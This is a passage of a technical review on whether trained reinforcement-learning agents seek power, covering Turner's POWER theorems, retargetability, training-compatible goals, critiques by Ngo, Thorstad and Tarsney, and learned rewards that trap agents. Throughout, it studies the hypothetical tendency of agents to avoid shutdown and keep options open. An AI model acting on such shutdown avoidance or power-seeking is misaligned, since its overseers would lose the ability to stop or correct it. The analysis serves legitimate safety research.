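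In other settings, training raises both. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal specifications for programs, which raised pass@256 from 85.7% to 96.3%. Of 300 problems, 33 were solved within 256 attempts only after training, and 1 only before. *KARL* (2026) found that an agent trained to search for information did better in two attempts than the original model in sixteen. Zhu and colleagues' agents, which act over many turns, also kept their advantage as the number of attempts grew, but it shrank, and on some tasks reversed, when the agents had only a few turns.

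The model's earlier training may explain part of the disagreement. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved mainly pass@1 if the model had already been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, but also improved pass@32 if it had not. The kind of task probably matters too. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that on factual questions, trained models had a large advantage with up to 64 attempts, but the advantage narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. This suggests that training mostly made facts already stored in the model easier to retrieve.

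Developers can also train a model directly on the gap between what it solves in one attempt and what it solves in several. Liu, Qian and Chen (2026), in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, selected logic problems that a model failed in one attempt but solved within eight, and trained it on its own correct answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, single-attempt accuracy on new problems rose from 55.4% to 70.7% on one benchmark and from 50.3% to 62.6% on another. Some of the selected answers may have been lucky guesses, because the questions were multiple-choice, but guessing wouldn't explain the improvement on new problems. Qwen2.5-7B improved by only about 0.3 points on each benchmark. Extra attempts recovered only about 2% of its test problems, so it had little unused ability for the training to turn into single-attempt accuracy.

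## What theorems about optimal agents say of a trained one

A theorem can cover a whole class of environments, while tests of a trained agent cover only the options and situations that someone thought to test. Turner and colleagues proved the best-known theorems about open options, but these assume an optimal agent, so they are about V*. To apply them to a trained agent, we need to know which steps of the proofs still hold when the agent's later behavior isn't optimal.

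### POWER as an average of optimal values

Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states and draw the reward function R from a probability distribution. They define the POWER of a state s as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over already being in s. The factor in front turns the discounted sum into an average reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

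Suppose each state's reward is an independent, uniform draw between 0 and 1. At a dead end, the agent gets R(s) on every later step, so V* − R(s) is R(s) × γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves R(s), which averages 1/2, so the POWER is 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to a neighboring state and stay there, it gets the higher of two draws, which averages 2/3, so the POWER is 2/3. If it can visit the neighbor but must come straight back, it can collect the neighbor's reward only every other step. The POWER is then (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

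### What "most reward functions" means

POWER depends on the distribution of R. If we knew that the dead end had a reward of 1 and every other state had a reward of 0, the dead end would have the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore prove results about swapping rewards between states.

The corridor illustrates the argument. The agent can end up in the side room or at one of the three doors in the hall, and there are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these places. Whenever the side room has the highest reward, swapping its reward with the left door's makes the hall the better choice. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so the hall is better in at least as many assignments as the side room. Swaps with the middle and right doors work too, and no two of the three swaps ever produce the same assignment. The hall is therefore better in at least three times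 as many assignments, and the actual count is 18 to 6.

Proposition 6.9 in the paper generalizes this to any two actions in a state. Suppose that swapping states in pairs turns every pattern of future visits available after action a′ into one available after action a. Then the same swap turns any reward function that favors a′ into one that favors a. So a is optimal for most reward functions if the agent can reach the states that follow the two actions only by taking one of them, and a leads to more POWER for most distributions if the agent can't return to the starting state after a′.

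In these results, "most" means that for any reward function, at least half of the ways of reassigning its rewards to states favor action a over the other action, not counting those that favor neither. Every reassignment counts equally, but Turner and colleagues point out that designers may be more likely to specify some reward functions than others.

A related theorem applies to shutdown, for agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited time. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. If the agent could instead remain in any of several other states, most reward functions make one of those better than shutdown.

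Suppose an agent in the corridor always takes the middle door and compares accurate on-policy values. It enters the hall only if the middle door gives more reward than the side room, which is true for 12 of the 24 assignments. The other two doors don't affect its choice, so the tendency to enter the hall disappears.

### More POWER, but optimal less often

Even optimal agents don't always head for the state with more POWER. In a counterexample by Turner and colleagues, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going northeast leads to one with a POWER of 2/3, but going north is optimal for only a third of the reward draws.

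An environment like the following would produce these numbers when γ is close to 1. In the north room, the agent can stay for good or walk on to the northeast room, where it can't stay but can exit to either of two permanent end states. So it has three possible endings from the north room and two from the northeast room. If the north room has the highest reward of the three, the agent should go there and stay. In the other two thirds of cases, it should head for one of the end states, and going through the north room would only delay it.

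The north room has higher POWER because it leads to an extra ending, which is the best one in a third of cases. Whether an agent prefers that ending depends on its particular goal, so when we know the goal, the higher average is of little use in predicting where the agent will go.

### POWER for an agent with limited skill

In their appendix on suboptimal agents, Turner and colleagues replace the optimal policy with the one that the agent can actually produce. They write pol(R) for the best policy the agent knows of for the reward function R. For γ below 1, the measure becomes

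$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^{\text{pol}(R)}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

In their example with five end states, the agent first goes left or right. The left state leads to two end states that are easy to reach. The right state leads to the other three, including the two that are almost impossible to find. With uniform rewards, the scores are:

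| What the agent can do | Start | Left state | Right state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Knows everything except the two hidden actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Acts optimally | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The ranking of the left and right states reverses as the agent learns. Ordinary POWER is higher on the right even for an agent that has almost no chance of finding the hidden actions.

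The random agent scores 1/2 everywhere because its policy doesn't depend on R. Any other policy that stays the same for every R, however skilled, also scores 1/2, because its expected reward on each step is the average draw. More options can't raise that score. A trained agent scores above 1/2 only if its behavior changes with the goal, like the agent that fetched whichever tool the screen requested.

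### Retargetable training

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimality. They consider any procedure that takes a parameter θ and gives a probability for each outcome. For example, θ could be the reward function used in training, and the outcome could be what the trained agent does.

The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if a single swap turns every θ that favors A into one that favors B. If n swaps do this, and they always produce different parameters within the allowed range, then among the permutations of any θ, at least n times as many favor B as favor A.

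Their introductory example is the video game Pac-Man, with three possible outcomes: a ghost kills the player, the player gets a cherry, or the player gets an apple. We can assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in six ways. An agent that maximizes utility chooses death in two of them and fruit in four.

The proof also covers decision rules that don't maximize anything, such as one that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only on a 1. Another example is a simple learner in a different game, Montezuma's Revenge, that tries five opening actions, estimates their rewards and then picks the best. That learner is retargetable in four ways, from "down" to each of the other four actions. The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that chooses death whatever its parameter, because that procedure isn't retargetable.

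The result depends on what is rewarded. Suppose every opening action except "down" kills the player. If rewards depend on the opening action, a learner still tends to choose something other than "down". If they depend on the screen the player sees much later, a capable learner tends to choose "down", because a living player can reach more screens.

Retargetability is a property of the training process, not of a single trained agent. If designers train 24 agents in the corridor, one for each assignment of the four rewards, and each agent learns to go to its best end state, 18 of them enter the hall. But each of the 18 goes there for the one door it has learned to open, and closing either of the others wouldn't change its on-policy value. As a group, the 24 agents tend to choose the place with more options, though none of them values an option it won't use.

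Poor exploration can also make training less retargetable. If the agent never tries the hall, it ends up in the side room no matter what rewards the doors lead to. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more powerful training methods will be more retargetable, since a useful method has to be able to train agents for many tasks.

### Goals compatible with training

Designers don't pick reward functions at random, and an agent may not learn the goal that its reward function expresses. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for both. They assume that the agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function, and that this goal is drawn at random from the training-compatible set. This set contains every reward function that makes the agent's actions optimal in the states it visited during training. In CoinRun, for example,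 it includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

The agent then enters a new situation, where it can shut down or continue. Shutting down gives a reward once. If the agent continues, it can reach n states that it can revisit repeatedly.

Suppose one goal in the set gives a reward of 5 for shutdown and 1 for each visit to a certain other state. After discounting, repeated visits count as four, so shutdown is better by 5 to 4. Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worth 1 and the other state worth 4 × 5 = 20. The new goal is still compatible with training, because the agent saw neither state during training. The same swap works for each of the n states, so for every goal that makes shutdown better, at least n make continuing better. With nine such states, at least 90% of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

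The proof assumes a finite environment, no negative rewards, and a discount factor high enough that repeated visits to each of the n states count as more than one visit. It also assumes that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training.

This last assumption lets the proof permute the rewards in the new situation freely, as if what the agent learned had no bearing on them. The theorem also requires the agent to act optimally for its learned goal in that situation. The theorem is therefore still about V*, but for the learned goal instead of the training reward.

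### The dispute over optimal policies

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to reasoning from optimal policies in an earlier online discussion with Turner. He argued that in anything like the real world, the optimal policy is impossibly complex and would take infinite computation to find. As an example, he said that humans following the optimal policy for reproduction would probably be born knowing enormous amounts, and that this doesn't help us predict what people do. He compared an optimal policy stored as a table to "a cheat sheet" rather than to skill at the task. He also thought that a randomly initialized network trained on a random reward function would probably get stuck early and never form goals.

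Turner first defended optimal policies as a simplified model. Most goals are easier to achieve if the agent isn't shut down. People can see this without being optimal, so a capable agent could too.

I find this reply stronger than the theorem it was defending, because it doesn't need optimality: shutdown can be costly under V^π too.

Turner later changed his mind and wrote that Ngo had been "very right". He said he regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on the power-seeking work and sometimes fantasized about retracting one or both papers. He still thought the theorems showed something interesting about agents that plan with an internal utility function.

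Turner expressed this regret while criticizing Krakovna and Kramar's result. His main complaint was that real networks don't learn goals in the way the two assume. His example was a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, it tended to go to that corner and look harder for the cheese once there. Turner had predicted this from what training had reinforced. A random draw from the training-compatible set would almost never predict it, because the set allows any reward in unfamiliar mazes.

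Krakovna agreed that the set doesn't predict how a network will generalize overall, but argued that it can still predict a tendency to seek power. She also meant "goal" broadly enough to include learned motivations like the network's attraction to cheese.

Turner had cited the CoinRun agent whose policy and critic were inconsistent. Daniel Filan replied that the theory doesn't require any component of a network to represent a reward or value function. He compared the agent to an object labeled with the wrong momentum, whose actual momentum is still conserved. A policy can likewise be optimal for some reward function even if its critic computes something else.

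Turner answered that we can nearly always find such a function after the fact, and that the assumption should be judged by whether it predicts behavior in advance. He still expected agents with learned, context-dependent goals to seek power, but didn't think the theorem was a valid argument for that expectation.

Filan's point is correct, but it doesn't restore the option value that V^π leaves out. The agent that always opens the middle door is optimal for a reward function that gives that door the highest reward. Under that function V^π equals V*, so the gap we calculated from the training reward disappears. The right door's option value also disappears, because closing that door would not lower V*. The habit also fits many reward functions that rank the other doors differently, so we can't infer from it what the agent will do if the middle door closes.

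### How much a count of goals predicts

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) doubts that counting reward functions tells us much about behavior. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he asks what would happen if designers replaced the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If the agent could also stay in any of these states, a Dreamland of nine states would have a POWER of 9/10, compared with 1/2 for ordinary shutdown. By the same counting argument, most reward functions would then favor entering a large enough Dreamland, and the danger would be easy to remove.

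One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the dream states as equally dull. Thorstad finds this reply reasonable, but accepting it means dropping the assumption that every reassignment of rewards counts equally. Entropy bonuses had a similar weakness, because listing a door twice raised the hall's soft value. Splitting a state into identical copies doesn't change V* or V^π for any one reward function, and it changes the count only if the copies can have different rewards.

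Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what permutations of those values would favor. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had these values reversed. Adding possible crimes to the list increases the number of permutations that favor crime, but barely makes that person more likely to commit one. Krakovna and Kramar answer part of this objection, since they permute only rewards that training did not constrain. But Thorstad expects capable agents to apply what they learn about values to new situations, whereas the proof treats rewards there as unconstrained.

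Thorstad also distinguishes between finding power useful, pursuing it, and pursuing it in ways that are catastrophic for others. Option value measures how much an agent would give up to keep its options, which the theorems don't establish. But option value depends on the value function, and for the rarely used right door it was ten times as large under V* as under V^π.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more favorable to the general idea and doesn't assume reinforcement learning. In the model, an agent moves through a decision tree toward a final outcome and maximizes expected utility. We know almost nothing about its utility function: no outcome is more likely than another to be the favorite, no utility function is ruled out in advance, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. The agent's power at each point in the tree depends on which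 lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) it can choose from there.

The agent is more likely than not to choose a branch that offers all the lotteries of another branch and some extra ones. It is almost certain to choose that branch if the branch also leaves room to improve on each of the other's lotteries in every direction, for example by providing money or computing power that helps with any goal.

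Most real choices give up some possibilities to gain others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can then predict the choice. Suppose there are four outcomes. On one branch, the agent can rule out one outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/3. On another, it can choose one outcome to have probability 1/2, and the rest have 1/6 each. Which branch is better depends on the agent's tastes:

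| Agent's utility function | Rule out one outcome | Favor one outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 for one outcome, 1 for the others | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1 for one outcome, 0 for the others | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tarsney concludes that power is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. It may be of little use for predicting what agents do in a world where many powerful agents compete.

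These results assume that the agent knows it will keep maximizing expected utility at every later choice. If its later choices are fixed habits, each branch gives it only one lottery, however many are available there, so one branch can't offer everything another does and more. This is why the habitual agent in the corridor split 12 to 12.

### When value becomes reward

Option value can affect the reward itself, as well as how an agent pursues it. Developers often learn a reward function from people's choices, and people often choose a situation for what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how badly this can go in an example with three states.

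The common state gives a reward of 0, the instrumental goal gives −1, and the terminal goal gives a large reward M. The agent can stay or move. Moving from the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε. Moving from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal, and from there the agent always returns to the common state.

Marklund and colleagues use M = 20 and ε = 1/15 in their illustration. With these values, the best policy always moves. A full cycle takes 17 steps on average, 15 of them in the common state, and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 1.12 per step.

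Because the process never ends, V* measures value relative to this average, with the common state's value set to 0. An agent at the instrumental goal has avoided an average wait of 15 steps, each of which would have fallen 1.12 short of the average, so the instrumental goal's value is 15 × 1.12 = 16.8. The terminal goal's value is 20 − 1.12 = 18.9.

Suppose the agent receives these values as its rewards. Completing the cycle earns an average of (16.8 + 18.9)/17 = 2.1 per step, but staying at the instrumental goal earns 16.8 per step. So the agent stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

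A partial mixture can be enough. Marklund and colleagues define the degree of conflation β by the learned reward

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V^*$$

up to shifting and scaling. With the numbers above, the agent gets stuck when β is greater than about 0.13. They prove that any fixed amount of conflation is enough if M is large and ε is small.

The instrumental goal is valuable because it gives the agent the option of moving on from it. When V* becomes the reward, the agent receives reward at every step for having this option, even if it never uses it.

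People might instead judge states by what the agent usually does next, which would put V^π into the reward. Marklund and colleagues don't work this case out, but the extended 2025 version of their paper states its theorem on reward learning for a general value function. Suppose people choose between single steps by comparing the values of the next states. Then a standard method learns those values as the reward, up to a constant, given unlimited data and comparisons that connect all the states.

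The following calculation is therefore a variation on their example. Suppose the agent that people have watched always tries to leave the common state, but at the instrumental goal it moves on with probability p per step. Its average reward is

$$r_\pi = \frac{20 - 1/p}{16 + 1/p}$$

By the same reasoning as before, V^π at the instrumental goal is 15 times this average. If we mix V^π into the reward and train a new agent to maximize the result, we get:

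| Chance p of moving on | True average reward of the observed agent | V^π of the instrumental goal | β above which the new agent gets stuck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.12 | 16.8 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 15.0 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 5.8 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | Never |
| 0 | −1 | −15 | Never |

On-policy values remove the problem only when the observed agent rarely moves on. If it usually moves on, V^π is close to V*, and using V^π as a reward is almost as dangerous as using V*.

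But if the reward contains V^π, learning it again can free a stuck agent. Suppose the new agent gets stuck at the instrumental goal, and the developers relearn the reward from judgments of its behavior. The goal's value falls from 16.8 to −15, because the agent never moves on. Training on the new values makes the agent complete the cycle again, but that brings the old values back, so the correction may not last. If the reward contains V* instead, the agent stays stuck, because V* doesn't depend on what the agent does.

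An ordinary critic doesn't create this incentive, because the TD error credits each step with the change in value, and staying in the same state doesn't change it. For a similar reason, Setlur and colleagues rewarded the change in a prover's success rate instead of the rate itself.

Marklund and colleagues also cite Knox and colleagues, who studied using the optimal advantage, Q* − V*, as the reward. In the three-state example, this reward would be 0 for moving on from the instrumental goal and −2.12 for each step spent waiting there, so the best policy would stay the same. But Knox and colleagues found that agents did poorly in several environments when the learned reward only approximated the optimal advantage.

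The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real learned rewards to be messier than their formula. But they point to a similar case in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward was high as the agent climbed, and the agent could stay at the top indefinitely, while finishing the level would have ended the game.

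Marklund and colleagues expect trouble when high-reward states are hard to revisit but the steps leading to them are easy to repeat. Shutdown could have both features. People who want an agent to shut down will value its steps toward shutdown, and an agent rewarded with this value may stay on to keep collecting it. If people judged the steps by V^π, they would stop valuing them once they saw that the agent never finished shutting down.
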